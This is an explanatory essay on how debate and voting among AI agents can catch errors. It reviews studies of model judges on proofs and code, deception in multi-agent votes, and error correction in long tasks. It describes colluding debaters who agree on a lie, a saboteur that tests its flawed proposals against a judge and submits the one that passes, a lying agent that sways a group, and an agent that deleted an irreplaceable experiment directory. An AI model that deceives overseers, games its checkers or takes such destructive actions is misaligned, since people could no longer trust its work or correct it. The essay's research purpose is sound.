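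Both theorems assume that debaters can carry out the honest strategy. In the noisy-judge protocol, honest debaters have to predict human answers to any question very accurately, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues conceded that this may overestimate what AI systems can do. In the prover-estimator protocol, an honest Alice has to know the answer to every subclaim she might have to defend. Both theorems also assume that the debaters compete. If two copies of a model cooperate, or exploit the scoring so that both always win, the guarantees no longer apply. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both agents when both seemed honest, but rejected the idea because the agents could agree on a lie.

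The judge has to be right on average about the small questions at the end of a debate. People tend to accept arguments for what they already believe, so a false opening statement that the judge thinks is obviously true may be hard to dislodge. Irving and colleagues suggested taking a majority vote among several randomly chosen judges, which helps with individual biases but not with shared ones. Choosing better judges and training them might help more. They also suggested finding out which kinds of question people judge badly, and not relying on debate for those.

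Even if all of this holds, the 95% is an average over the questions used in training. A system could still be wrong every time on some rare kind of question, and repeating the debate wouldn't help. And as Holland and colleagues showed, a debater that is never wrong can still choose among true arguments to serve some other aim. This is why the safety case needs its third claim, that mistakes at the permitted rate do no unacceptable harm. That claim may be reasonable for research advice that people will check before using, but it does not hold for decisions where a single mistake could be catastrophic. Christiano wanted reliability amplification largely for those decisions.

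## How well do current models tell good work from bad?

Debate needs a judge who is usually right about small questions, and Christiano's vote needs aligned agents that prefer good proposals to bad ones. Researchers have measured both abilities in language models, mostly on mathematics and code, where a test or an expert can determine which answers are right. Most of the judges tested date from the first half of 2026 or earlier, and developers have since released stronger models.

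A checker with no skill can still have high accuracy. If 90 of 100 proposals are good, a checker that accepts everything is right 90% of the time, yet its verdicts carry no information. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the share of good work that a checker accepts and the share of bad work that it rejects. A checker that always accepts, always rejects or tosses a coin scores 50%. The advantage *g* is balanced accuracy minus one half. It equals (*a* − *f*)/2, where *a* and *f* are the rates at which the checker accepts good and bad proposals.

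### Judging proofs

Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, tested six models on proofs that other models had written for olympiad-level problems and human experts had graded. Averaged over three prompts, balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B, a small open-weight model, to 87.7% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Those scores are substantial advantages over chance, of about 0.27 and 0.38.

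The results depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. A prompt that demanded strict step-by-step checking made the models reject many correct proofs, and Naik and colleagues report that it reduced GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by 27.3%. Compared with the two frontier models, the smaller models were an average of 13.3 percentage points more likely to accept flawed proofs, but only 1.1 points more likely to reject correct ones.

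Two errors explained many of the wrong acceptances. Sometimes a judge repeated the faulty step and approved it. At other times it found a gap, supplied the missing argument itself and approved the repaired proof instead of the one it was given. The second error is worrying for a vote, because an aligned agent could fill the gaps in a saboteur's plan and then approve it.

Naik and colleagues then searched for prompts that would counter these habits and ended up with twelve. One instructs the model to repair the proof and to reject it if it needs real repairs. At least one of the twelve led the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B to the right error in 137 of 140 flawed proofs, while the strictest single prompt did so in 108. But these prompts also rejected up to 37.3% of correct proofs, so a group that let any one of them veto a proof would reject a lot of good work.

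Their final method therefore uses twelve calls, five with one general prompt and seven with specialised ones, and accepts a proof if at least eight calls approve it. They tuned it on GPT-OSS-120B alone, but it also helped the other open-weight models. On one of the three datasets, it raised Qwen3.5-35B from 75.5% to 85.2%. Asking the same model the same question repeatedly had helped very little in Li and Hai's experiments, so much of the gain probably comes from asking different questions.

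Models perform much worse on hard problems than these averages suggest. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, a paper from November 2025, describes a test in which GPT-5 judged 48 attempted proofs of two hard problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. All 48 had critical errors, and GPT-5 accepted seven of them (14.6%). With so few proofs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 27%. A checker that rejected everything would have scored 100%, so the test measures only false acceptances, not whether GPT-5 can recognise a correct proof.

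Neither giving GPT-5 a correct solution nor taking a majority vote over five verdicts stopped it from accepting wrong proofs. If only one attempt in a hundred were correct, about fourteen of every fifteen proofs that GPT-5 accepted would be wrong, even if it never rejected a correct one.

Other model judges are sometimes too lenient and sometimes too strict. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), on the mathematics evaluation platform MathArena, reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 made significant errors when they graded proofs from the 2026 olympiad, and gave some models higher scores than human graders did. *LemmaBench* (2026) reports that on research-level mathematics, model judges tend to reject proofs over imprecisions that a human reader would ignore. A developer who measures *a* and *f* on one kind of proof can't assume that the same values hold for another.

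MathArena also asked models to prove false statements. Most usually claimed to have a proof, and only GPT-5.5 did well, scoring 72%. An agent that goes along with a false premise in its own work may do the same when it reviews someone else's.

### Judging code

*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) measured both error rates on more than 700 small programming tasks from three public collections, HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs. Each task had a correct program and a buggy one, and five models had to judge, without running the code, whether each program met the written requirement. A model with no skill would accept correct and buggy programs equally often. The table gives some of the results, with the advantage *g* and the likelihood ratio Λ calculated from them.

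| Judge and prompt | Collection | Correct programs accepted | Buggy programs accepted | *g* | Λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, verdict only | HumanEval | 73.8% | 2.4% | 0.36 | 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, verdict, explanation and fix | HumanEval | 64.0% | 0.6% | 0.32 | 105 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, verdict only | QuixBugs | 60.0% | 5.0% | 0.28 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, verdict only | MBPP | 41.5% | 6.6% | 0.17 | 6.3 |
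| Mistral Small 3.1, verdict only | QuixBugs | 60.0% | 40.0% | 0.10 | 1.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, verdict, explanation and fix | QuixBugs | 22.5% | 30.0% | −0.04 | 0.75 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newest model in the study, rejected more than half of the correct MBPP programs. But it rarely accepted a buggy one, so its approval was still good evidence that a program was correct. Asking it to explain its verdict and suggest a fix made it stricter, which lowered *g* on HumanEval and raised Λ. A group that can easily get new proposals would prefer the stricter prompt, while a group choosing between two proposals would do better with the plain one. The Λ of 105 is uncertain because the model accepted only one of 164 buggy programs.

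Mistral Small 3.1, an open-weight model, happens to have the same rates as the weak checker in the earlier calculations. Llama 3.1 8B accepted 12 of 40 buggy programs and 9 of 40 correct ones. That difference could easily be chance, but it shows no sign of skill.

Jin and Chen also sorted 4,190 explanations that the models gave for rejecting correct programs. In nearly half, the model claimed in broad terms that the logic was wrong, often without giving an input on which the program would fail. In another 14%, it invented requirements that weren't in the task. Jin and Chen suggest running the original program and the model's proposed fix against tests, and keeping the objection only if the results support it. Where somebody can write the tests, the decision then no longer depends on the model's judgment.

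Judges also struggle when the error depends on a fact outside the program. *Delulu* (2026), a benchmark of invented details in code, tested four models on about 40,000 pairs, each containing a real completion and one that Claude Sonnet had altered. A judge scored a point only if it got both right, so random guessing would score 25% and approving everything would score zero. When the altered part was an imported package's name, every judge scored below 56%. GPT-5.1 and two versions of GPT-5.2 scored between 52% and 90%, depending on the kind of error, and the open-weight model GLM-4.7 scored between 17% and 42%.

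This kind of score limits the possible values of *g*. If a judge gets both members of a pair right with probability *c*, its balanced accuracy is between *c* and (1+*c*)/2. So GLM-4.7's advantage was at most 0.085 on the kind of error it handled worst, and a judge at 56% has an advantage between 0.06 and 0.28. These results come from a first pass in which nobody ran the code, so some completions counted as wrong may have been valid.

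### Finding the error and fixing it

A group can discard a bad proposal without knowing what is wrong with it. But an agent in a debate has to point to the faulty step, and a group that wants to repair a proposal also needs a correction.

Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025), in *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, tested whether models could find the first wrong step in solutions that all contained a mistake. Picking a step at random succeeds 18.3% of the time on their school-level word problems and 9.5% of the time on a harder set with longer solutions. They gave the model the problem and the faulty solution, either alone, with a reference solution, or with a version of the reference that the model had first rewritten to follow the faulty solution's method.

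| Model | Problems | Faulty solution only | With reference solution | With rewritten reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | School-level | 54.5% | 63.6% | 64.6% |
| GPT-4o | Harder | 39.3% | 43.7% | 49.4% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Harder | 24.1% | 39.5% | 47.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Math | School-level | 45.0% | 30.4% | 19.1% |

GPT-4o did three to four times better than chance, so the paper's title overstates the failure. But it missed about half of the errors on the harder set, even when given the answer. Qwen2.5-72B-Math, a model specialised for solving such problems, fell to chance level when it had to rewrite the reference. It often left the student's mistake in place and invented later steps to reach the right final answer. Across all the models, the ability to solve a problem was only weakly related to finding the error in someone else's attempt. These models date from 2024 or early 2025,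 and newer ones probably do better.

Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, tested how often models that were already old detected and corrected their own wrong answers to school mathematics problems. GPT-3.5 recognised 82% of its wrong answers as wrong but fixed only 27%, whereas Claude 3 Haiku recognised 10% and fixed 29%. A model can fix an answer it never identified as wrong if it solves the problem again and happens to get it right.

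We can't learn much about skill from Li's detection scores, because the test contained only wrong solutions and a model that called everything wrong would have scored 100%. GPT-3.5 may be good at finding mistakes or just inclined to object, and Claude 3 Haiku may tend to approve its own work. Li also concludes that hints about the location of an error hurt all three models, but in the paper's table DeepSeek's corrections rose from 5 to 8 out of 30. That is too few cases to say much either way. The hints also came from the models themselves, so many may have pointed to the wrong step.

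### Does a critic help the judge?

In a debate, the judge can draw on someone else's criticism as well as its own reading. Earlier experiments gave mixed results, according to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026). In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debate helped judges who couldn't see a text that the debaters had read. The same year, Kenton and colleagues found weak effects or none when a weaker judge could see everything relevant. This suggests that some of debate's early success came from debaters quoting evidence to a judge who lacked it. A vote among agents that can all read the same proposal is closer to Kenton's setting.

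Elasky and colleagues also let the judge see everything. A strong model, the proposer, solved a problem and argued for its answer. A critic, another copy of the same model, agreed or disagreed and argued for its own view. A weaker judge then ruled on whether the answer was correct. The researchers compared this with "open consultancy", which has a proposer but no critic. Neither version required a model to defend an answer it judged to be wrong.

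The problems came from CodeContests+, a set of programming competition tasks, and ARC-AGI-2, where the solver has to infer a rule from examples of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid. After exclusions, 976 programming problems and 120 grid problems remained. Tests and hidden solutions determined which answers were right.

They scored the judges by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for correct and incorrect answers. The F1 score for each class combines precision (the share of the judge's labels for that class that are right) and recall (the share of answers in that class that the judge finds). If a proposer is right 74% of the time, a judge that accepts everything has an accuracy of 74% but a macro-F1 of only 0.42, while a judge that tosses a coin gets about 0.47.

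A judge can get a high F1 score by flagging most solutions as faulty, even if it can't tell good ones from bad. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) reports an F1 of 0.90 for Gemini 2.5 Pro at spotting solutions that reach the right answer by faulty reasoning. A judge that flagged every solution would get 0.67 if half of them were faulty, and 0.89 if four fifths were.

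Elasky and colleagues tested five pairs of models.

| Debaters and judge | Problems | Solved alone by debater and judge | Change in macro-F1 with a critic | Judge checks for itself, without and with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7%, 65.2% | +14.0 points | 99%, 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Grids | 62.5%, 12.5% | +14.0 points | 88%, 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Grids | 60.5%, 28.8% | +15.7 points | 100%, 100% |
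| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7%, 59.0% | +1.4 points | 82%, 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2%, 52.0% | −0.2 points | 67%, 53% |

The critic clearly helped in the first three pairs, and the small changes in the other two could be chance. With a simpler prompt, the first pair's gain shrank to 7.3 points, mainly because the judge did better on its own. The critic mostly helped the judge reject wrong answers. In the first three pairs, false acceptances fell by 7.3 to 10 percentage points while false rejections stayed roughly level, which would add about 0.04 to 0.05 to *g*.

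One difference between these pairs and the others was that the critic could tell right answers from wrong ones better than the judge could from the proposer's answer alone. In the two pairs without a gain, the critic and judge were about equally good at this. Every model was better at checking answers than at producing them, so that gap didn't predict where a critic would help.

Second, the judges in the successful pairs treated the critic's objection as a claim to check. The last column of the table shows how often a judge worked through the problem itself before reaching a correct verdict. With gpt-oss-20B, this fell from 82% to 31% when a critic was added, because the judge began to summarise the two sides' arguments instead. Where a critic helped, the judge scored within about three points of the critic's own macro-F1, so the critic's ability seems to limit how well the judge can do.

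In Christiano's simplest design, the voters are copies of one agent, so no critic is better than the judge. If the first condition holds generally, discussion then can't give the judge a better signal than its own. A critic would need some other advantage, such as more time, a search tool or knowledge of how it reached its own proposal.

Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish a rule. Neither condition held in the two unsuccessful pairs, so the experiment can't show which one matters more. The grid problems were also much harder than the programming problems, and the three successful pairs were the most capable ones. No one told the critic to mislead, and most of its mistakes came from wrongly agreeing with the proposer. A judge that adopts an honest critic's verdicts might also adopt a dishonest critic's.

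Rebuttals made no measurable difference. The judge did as well after seeing only the proposer's answer and the critic's first response as it did after the full debate, and in the pairs that improved, it reached the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases. On code, the researchers also tried adding a second independent consultant, but this didn't close the gap.

In the theorems about debate, many rounds help because they narrow a huge argument down to one step. The problems here were small enough for a judge to check the whole answer, so the result may not carry over to tasks where the judge can't do that. The result also covers only the use of debate to grade answers, so it doesn't show whether rebuttals would help in training.

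### Does discussion improve a vote?

Christiano's agents talk before they vote. Several experiments compare that arrangement with simply collecting answers and counting them.

*Debate or Vote* (2025) compares debate with voting, using small models on seven tests, and finds that voting without discussion accounts for most of the gains earlier researchers attributed to debate. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 72.1% alone and 76.9% when several copies answered independently and took a majority vote. Voting raised a second model's average from 62.0% to 72.4%. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) cites an experiment in which weak models corrected only 3.6% of biased positions during debates because they tended to give way to the majority.

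Batra, Thukral and colleagues ran a more careful comparison in *Who Convinced Whom?* (October 2026). Three copies of one model exchanged answers and reasons for three rounds. As a control, the same copies reconsidered their answers for three rounds without seeing each other's. The 2,400 questions covered knowledge, moral judgement and safety, and 1,700 had a reference answer. The models were small open-weight versions of Qwen, Llama and Gemma.

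Discussion raised accuracy over the initial vote by 1.2 percentage points for Qwen and Gemma. Llama's gain of 0.5 points could be chance. All three agents agreed on a wrong answer more often after discussion than after private reflection, by 3.1 points for Qwen, 3.6 for Gemma and 7.4 for Llama. Agreement also became weaker evidence that a decision was right. After twelve rounds, three agents who had talked were equivalent to only 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 for agents who had reflected alone.

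The agents often changed their answers before they had written any reasoning. Batra and colleagues made them answer as soon as they had read the others' messages. For Qwen, 65.4% of the changes made in discussion had already happened at that point, compared with 22.3% of those made in private reflection. Much of the agents' written reasoning therefore seems to have justified decisions they had already made.

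Conformity mostly strengthened the initial majority view. Of the groups that began split two to one and ended unanimous, 73% to 83% settled on the original majority's answer. This could help Christiano's group, since two of its three members are aligned in the case that matters, but only if those two start with the same answer, which they usually won't when many answers are good.

A bad agent could also exploit the cues that influenced the models. The researchers described a message as coming from a professor or an ordinary member of the public, with a strong, poor or unknown track record. A good track record influenced all three models more than professional status did, and a professor with a poor record was less persuasive than an agent with no description. Relying on track records is sensible if they are genuine, but if agents can describe themselves, a saboteur will claim an excellent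 record.

### One liar among five

None of these groups contained a bad agent, but Yan, Yue and colleagues (2026) included one in *When Truth Is Distributed*. They gave five copies of a model different parts of a story in which characters moved an object from place to place, and asked where it ended up. No agent had seen every move, but together they had enough information to work out the answer. The researchers tested GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.5 in separate groups.

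In one of the stories, a turnip starts in a green pantry, moves to a blue box and then a green bottle, and returns to the pantry. Hannah and Lucas both know about the last move. In the honest version, Hannah reports it. In the deceptive version, she claims that the turnip then went back to the green bottle. Her claim makes Lucas's report look out of date, though it is still true.

The agents gave testimony, discussed it for three rounds and voted, with "unknown" as an option. Yan and colleagues counted only the votes of the four agents other than Hannah and required three of them to agree. Before any testimony, no group found the right place, so the baseline without communication is zero. Each version had 360 runs.

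| | Everyone honest | One deceiver |
|---|---|---|
| Right majority after testimony, before discussion | 61.7% | 12.2% |
| Right majority after three rounds of discussion | 72.5% | 14.2% |

Discussion raised the share of groups with a correct majority by 10.8 percentage points when everyone was honest, and by about 2 points when one agent was lying. In groups with a liar, it also raised the share that settled on the liar's answer by 15.8 points. By the end, more than 40% of these groups had agreed on the false location. Picking one of the five members at random would select the liar 20% of the time, but the comparison isn't exact because most members couldn't have named any location on their own.

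The Grok 4.5 group had the highest share of correct majorities when every agent told the truth. It was also the most vulnerable to lying, and its share fell by 79 percentage points when one agent lied.

Yan and colleagues then used GPT-5.5 to test whether the damage came from the lie or from the liar's persistence. The other four agents found the right answer in 93 of 120 stories when Hannah's counterpart left without testifying, in about 37 when it gave false testimony and left before the discussion, and in 31 when it stayed and kept arguing. Most of the harm came from one false report that the honest agents kept repeating.

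When three observers with no evidence of their own took part in the discussion, agreement on the false answer fell by 90%, but the group didn't reach the right answer more often. Wrong decisions mostly became no decision, which is still much safer for a group that can refuse to act.

Honest agents have a harder task in this experiment than they would in Christiano's vote. The deceiver had first-hand evidence that the others couldn't check, whereas agents in Christiano's vote can read one another's proposals. Yan and colleagues also put a liar in every group in the deceptive version. If each agent had a 1% chance of being bad, only about one in twenty groups of five would contain a bad agent. But the experiment reproduces the informed oversight problem, in which a bad agent's claims rest on something nobody else has seen. That problem will arise whenever agents do research or explore a computer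 system separately.

### Which of these advantages are large enough?

With a starting failure rate of 1%, the repeated vote under the lottery rule needs an advantage of only about 0.005, which almost every judge above would have. The table shows how much some of the measured advantages would help if they applied to bad agents' proposals and stayed the same at every level.

| Judge and test | *g* | Starting failure rates that shrink | Agents needed to get from 1% to below 0.1% |
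|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro on olympiad proofs | 0.38 | below 43% | 9 |
| Qwen3.5-35B on olympiad proofs | 0.27 | below 35% | 81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 on MBPP | 0.17 | below 26% | 729 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 on QuixBugs | 0.10 | below 17% | 177,147 |

The voting rule matters for weaker judges. With Christiano's approval vote and one bad agent among three, the bad proposal would win about 18% of the time if the judges were as accurate as Claude Sonnet 4.5 on MBPP, compared with 33% if the winner were picked at random. If the judges were as accurate as Mistral Small 3.1 on QuixBugs, the bad proposal would win 43% of the time, so approval voting would make the group less reliable than a single agent. With the same judges, the lottery rule would reduce this to 27%.

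These figures measure how well models catch honest mistakes. The flawed proofs came from models that were trying to solve the problem, and the buggy programs contained small faults that nobody had hidden. The critics in Elasky and colleagues' debates were trying to be right. A saboteur would instead choose its most convincing proposal.

GPT-5 accepted seven of 48 flawed olympiad proofs, so a proposer that could produce 48 such attempts and test them privately against the same judge would have seven to choose from. A majority of five verdicts would not reliably reject them, because voting did not fix this problem in the original test. *f* could therefore approach 100% for the attempt the proposer finally submits, even though the judge rejects 85% of an honest proposer's flawed attempts.

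Yan and colleagues come closest to measuring the advantage against a liar. Among agents whose statements drew on both the true and the false testimony, fewer than 45% voted for the truth. This gives no sign of an advantage, though some of the others answered "unknown", so the agents weren't choosing between only two options. In the last round, 70.7% of statements by the three members without first-hand knowledge of the final move endorsed the deceiver's location, and 25.4% endorsed the honest witness's.

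## Can error correction keep pace in long tasks?

Those tests each concerned a single proof, program or answer, but a long task involves many decisions. If a task has n steps, each right with probability p independently of the others, and every step has to be right, the task succeeds with probability pⁿ.

Real models can follow this formula quite closely. In one experiment in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had to update a number sixteen times in a row, each time multiplying it by one constant, adding another and keeping the last sixteen digits. It got a single update wrong 4.9% of the time, so the formula predicts that it would get a whole chain right 0.951¹⁶, or 45%, of the time. It completed 51 of 100 chains, and chance could explain the difference.

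Repeating the whole task is a poor way to correct errors. If an agent gets each step right with probability 0.99, it needs about 23,000 attempts on average to produce one flawless run of 1,000 steps. That is 23 million steps, and somebody still has to recognise the good run among the failures. If a perfect checker looks at each step and the agent immediately redoes the wrong ones, the same task takes about 1,010 steps and 1,010 checks.

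Since checks cost something too, checking after every step isn't always best. Suppose a check costs v times as much as a step, and after every k steps a perfect checker sends the agent back to the last approved point if anything is wrong. Each block of k steps then needs p^(−k) attempts on average, so a task of n steps costs

(n/k)(k + v) p^(−k).

For GPT-6 Astra's sixteen updates, with a check counted as 0.87 of a step, this comes to 31.5 steps' worth of work with a check after every step, 23.8 with a check after every fourth, and 37.7 with a single check at the end. In a test on 100 new chains, checking every fourth step took 25.2 steps' worth of work, and only one chain failed. Each block was about as easy to check as one step because the researchers' program had merged the block's arithmetic into a single formula, which is possible in few tasks.

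Late correction also can't undo some mistakes. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examines 2,518 runs by AI agents in software engineering, computer use and science. In one of them, an agent ran out of disk space and deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The benchmark still scored the run as solved. An audit of all the runs flagged 65 unsafe actions, three quarters of them irreversible.

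### A million moves without a mistake

A striking demonstration of step-by-step correction used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the stack from the first peg to the third, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A puzzle with D disks takes at least 2^D − 1 moves. Language models that write out the whole solution can usually solve the puzzle with five or six disks, but their success rate drops sharply with more.

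Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with twenty disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They used a separate model call for each move. The prompt contained the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The model returned one move and the resulting position, which went to the next call. The strategy was to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move hadn't moved it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that left it in place.

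The system held a separate vote on each step, drawing independent answers from the model until one answer had k more votes than any other. This rule, called first-to-ahead-by-k, is related to the sequential test for checking proposals.

To see what the rule achieves, suppose that each vote is right with probability p and that all wrong votes go to the same wrong answer, which is the worst case. Any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead contains some number j of wrong votes and j + k right ones, so its probability is p^(j+k)(1−p)^j. Swapping every vote gives a mirror-image sequence that ends with the wrong answer k ahead, and its probability is (1−p)^(j+k) p^j. The sequence that favours the right answer is (p/(1−p))^k times as likely as its mirror image, whatever j is. The vote therefore picks the right answer with probability

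1 / (1 + ((1−p)/p)^k),

and all n steps come out right with that probability raised to the power n. The average number of votes per step is about k/(2p−1). The table gives the results for the twenty-disk puzzle if each vote is right 99% of the time.

| Lead k | Steps that go wrong after the vote | Chance of a flawless run | Calls to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | almost 0% | 1.0 million |
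| 2 | 1 in 9,800 | almost 0% | 2.1 million |
| 3 | 1 in 970,000 | 34% | 3.2 million |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% | 4.3 million |
| 5 | 1 in 9.5 billion | 99.99% | 5.3 million |

Raising k from 3 to 4 increases the cost by a third and makes a run that would probably fail almost certain to succeed. The required lead, k, grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so k = 5 would solve a thirty-disk puzzle, which takes more than a billion moves, about 89% of the time.

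The task costs more if each agent makes more than one move per call. Two answers count as the same vote only if every move matches, and an agent that gets each move right with probability p gets all m moves right with probability p^m. By the paper's formula, at p = 0.99 the whole task costs about 9% more with ten moves per call than with one, 2.7 times as much with a hundred, and about 23,000 times as much with a thousand.

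Meyerson and colleagues knew the right answer to every step, so they could estimate each model's error rate on random steps before the main run. Small models that answer without long reasoning did about as well on single steps as more advanced reasoning models, and they cost less. gpt-oss-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, had the lowest projected cost, but the researchers found its hosting service less dependable and chose gpt-4.1-mini instead. For a 95% chance of success with this model, they needed a lead of k = 3 votes, which meant at least 3.1 million calls. By the formula, that lead is enough as long as fewer than about 0.36% of votes are wrong, and roughly 0.1% of gpt-4.1-mini's shorter responses were wrong.

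Before counting responses, the system also discarded suspicious ones, meaning any that were longer than 750 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) or in the wrong format, such as a position that didn't list all twenty disks exactly once. Roughly one in ten responses longer than about 700 tokens was wrong. In one of these, the model misread which disk was on top of a peg and kept contradicting itself until it hit the length limit.

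Long responses were rare, so discarding them barely changed the average error rate, but it did more to prevent the first two votes on a step from both being wrong. If every step had the same error rate and the votes were independent, this should have happened on at most one or two steps in the whole run. It happened on many more when the researchers accepted long responses and repaired bad formatting.

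The run finished without a wrong move. After the first three rounds of voting, the number of undecided steps fell exponentially, but one step needed eighteen votes. At that step, two wrong answers competed with the right one. Both came from reading a stack upside down and proposing the same illegal move, and they differed only in how the resulting position was written, so their votes were counted separately.

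### What ordinary work lacks

Meyerson and colleagues knew in advance how to divide the puzzle into steps and put the strategy in every prompt. They described their experiment as a test of execution, as distinct from the insight needed to find a plan. They also tried a more general version in which agents split a multiplication into smaller problems and voted on both the splits and the answers. With enough votes, this version always multiplied two five-digit numbers correctly, and it succeeded about 95% of the time with six-digit numbers. This is encouraging, but the rules of multiplication are well known too, and nobody has shown that agents can work out how to split up a research project in this way.

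Every step of the puzzle also had exactly one right answer, so the system could count identical replies, whereas agents writing a report may give different answers that are equally good. The next agent needed only the positions of the disks to continue. Christiano wanted his agents to build a shared state from which any of them could continue the work, and in this puzzle that state is three short lists of numbers.

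The errors also had to be mostly independent. Meyerson and colleagues ran gpt-4.1-mini twice on 10,000 random steps and found no step that it got wrong both times. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) tried the same kind of vote on Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which red and blue pieces in a single row have to swap sides. With twelve pieces of each colour, it takes only 168 moves. OpenAI's o4-mini was wrong at most 8% of the time on any step of the Towers of Hanoi with up to twelve disks, but it was wrong more than half the time on a few steps of Checkers Jumping. It tended to lose count of the pieces in a long row of one colour.

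Voting lowers an agent's accuracy on a step it usually gets wrong. If an agent gets a step right 40% of the time, the formula gives 23% with a lead of three votes and under 2% with a lead of ten. One such step can ruin the task, even if the agent gets the other 167 right.

To remedy this, Pushkin and Abbé had the model predict eight moves at a time whenever the first votes disagreed, and pooled its predictions from the current position and the one before. In one version of the puzzle, GPT-5.2 got the hardest step right half the time when it started there, 74% of the time when it started one move earlier, and every time when it started two moves earlier. Splitting the task into isolated steps had therefore removed context that the model could use to avoid the mistake. With the new method, o4-mini solved the puzzle in 56% of runs with twelve pieces a side and 76% with thirteen, whereas working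 in isolated steps had failed beyond eleven. The method used more than four times as many tokens as plain voting.

The remedy depends on some disagreement among the first votes. In the longest puzzles, GPT-5.2 and a Qwen model so often agreed on a wrong move that the researchers had to draw 70 votes per step to make a false consensus less likely. The hard steps differed from one model to another, so a mixture of models might also help, but Pushkin and Abbé didn't test that. But in *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026), a vote among three versions of an agent that identifies hazards protected against the weakest version but didn't clearly beat the best one.

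In less artificial tasks, mistakes also come in runs. Human annotators working with Rahman and colleagues checked each step of the software and computer-use runs for correctness. After a correct step, the agent's next step was wrong 3.0% of the time in software engineering and 5.3% in computer use. After a wrong step, those figures rose to 40.4% and 58.1%. Some of the rise probably comes from pooling easy tasks with hard ones, since an agent makes mistakes throughout a task that is too hard for it. Even so, a simple pⁿ doesn't describe such work well.

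At those rates, an agent would complete a run of average length without a mistake about 43% of the time in software engineering and 17% in computer use. Agents still solved the task in 30.5% of the runs that contained a mistake. Software agents recovered best. They overlooked their mistakes in 76% of cases but still solved the task 72% of the time, because a failing test or an error message exposed the problem. Computer-use agents usually noticed that something was wrong but solved only 19% of their tasks. Tests let software agents correct individual steps without relying on anybody's judgement.

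Correcting the first mistake wouldn't rescue every run, because about 43% of the failed runs got worse gradually, with no single turning point. Groups of agents also miss chances to correct errors. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) read 95 failed runs by six systems of cooperating agents. The error typically entered about a fifth of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it.

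### A checker that sometimes makes things worse

Most working systems can't vote on identical answers. They check a result and try to repair it, and both the checker and the repairer make mistakes. Dastidar (2026), in *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?*, describes this with four rates:

- c is the chance that the checker catches a real error.
- r is the chance that the agent then fixes it.
- h is the chance of a false alarm on good work.
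- b is the chance that responding to a false alarm breaks the good work.

If a step is right with probability p before the check, then afterwards it is right with probability

p(1 − hb) + (1 − p)cr.

The loop helps only if (1−p)cr is greater than phb, which means that it repairs more bad steps than it ruins good ones.

Dastidar measured these rates for a business assistant sold by his company, Leni, on 400 spreadsheet tasks from a public benchmark. Claude Opus 4.6 edited each workbook, an ordinary spreadsheet program recalculated the formulas, and a small specially trained model compared the results with the request. When this checker found a discrepancy, Claude tried to fix it. The checker caught 8 of 40 wrong workbooks, so c was about 0.20, and Claude repaired 6 of those 8, so r was 0.75. The checker raised no false alarms on the 357 correct workbooks, so h is at most about 1% and there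 were no data on b.

The loop raised the score from 89.75% to 91.25%. This matches the formula, which gives a gain of 10.25% × 0.20 × 0.75, or about 1.5 points. Even if the false-alarm rate h were 1% and every false alarm had destroyed a good workbook, the loss would have been only 0.9 points. For the odds rule, the checker accepts all good work and 80% of bad work, so its advantage *g* is 0.10 and one approval multiplies the odds that a workbook is right by only 1.25.

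The same loop would be riskier in a long chain of reliable steps, where there are far fewer errors to catch and far more good steps to damage. Suppose each step is right 99% of the time. With c = 0.20, r = 0.75 and no false alarms, the check raises that to 99.15%, and a task of 100 steps succeeds 43% of the time instead of 37%. If the checker also raises a false alarm on 1% of good steps and half of these alarms break something, the success rate falls to 26%.

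These are a vendor's measurements of its own product on a benchmark, not on customers' work. They cover whole tasks rather than individual steps, and Dastidar acknowledges that he hasn't tested the formula's prediction that checking matters more in longer chains. In a single preliminary run, he replaced the small checker with the model that had written the workbook, and the number of repaired tasks fell from six to two. This suggests that agents are poor at checking their own work, but the evidence is thin.

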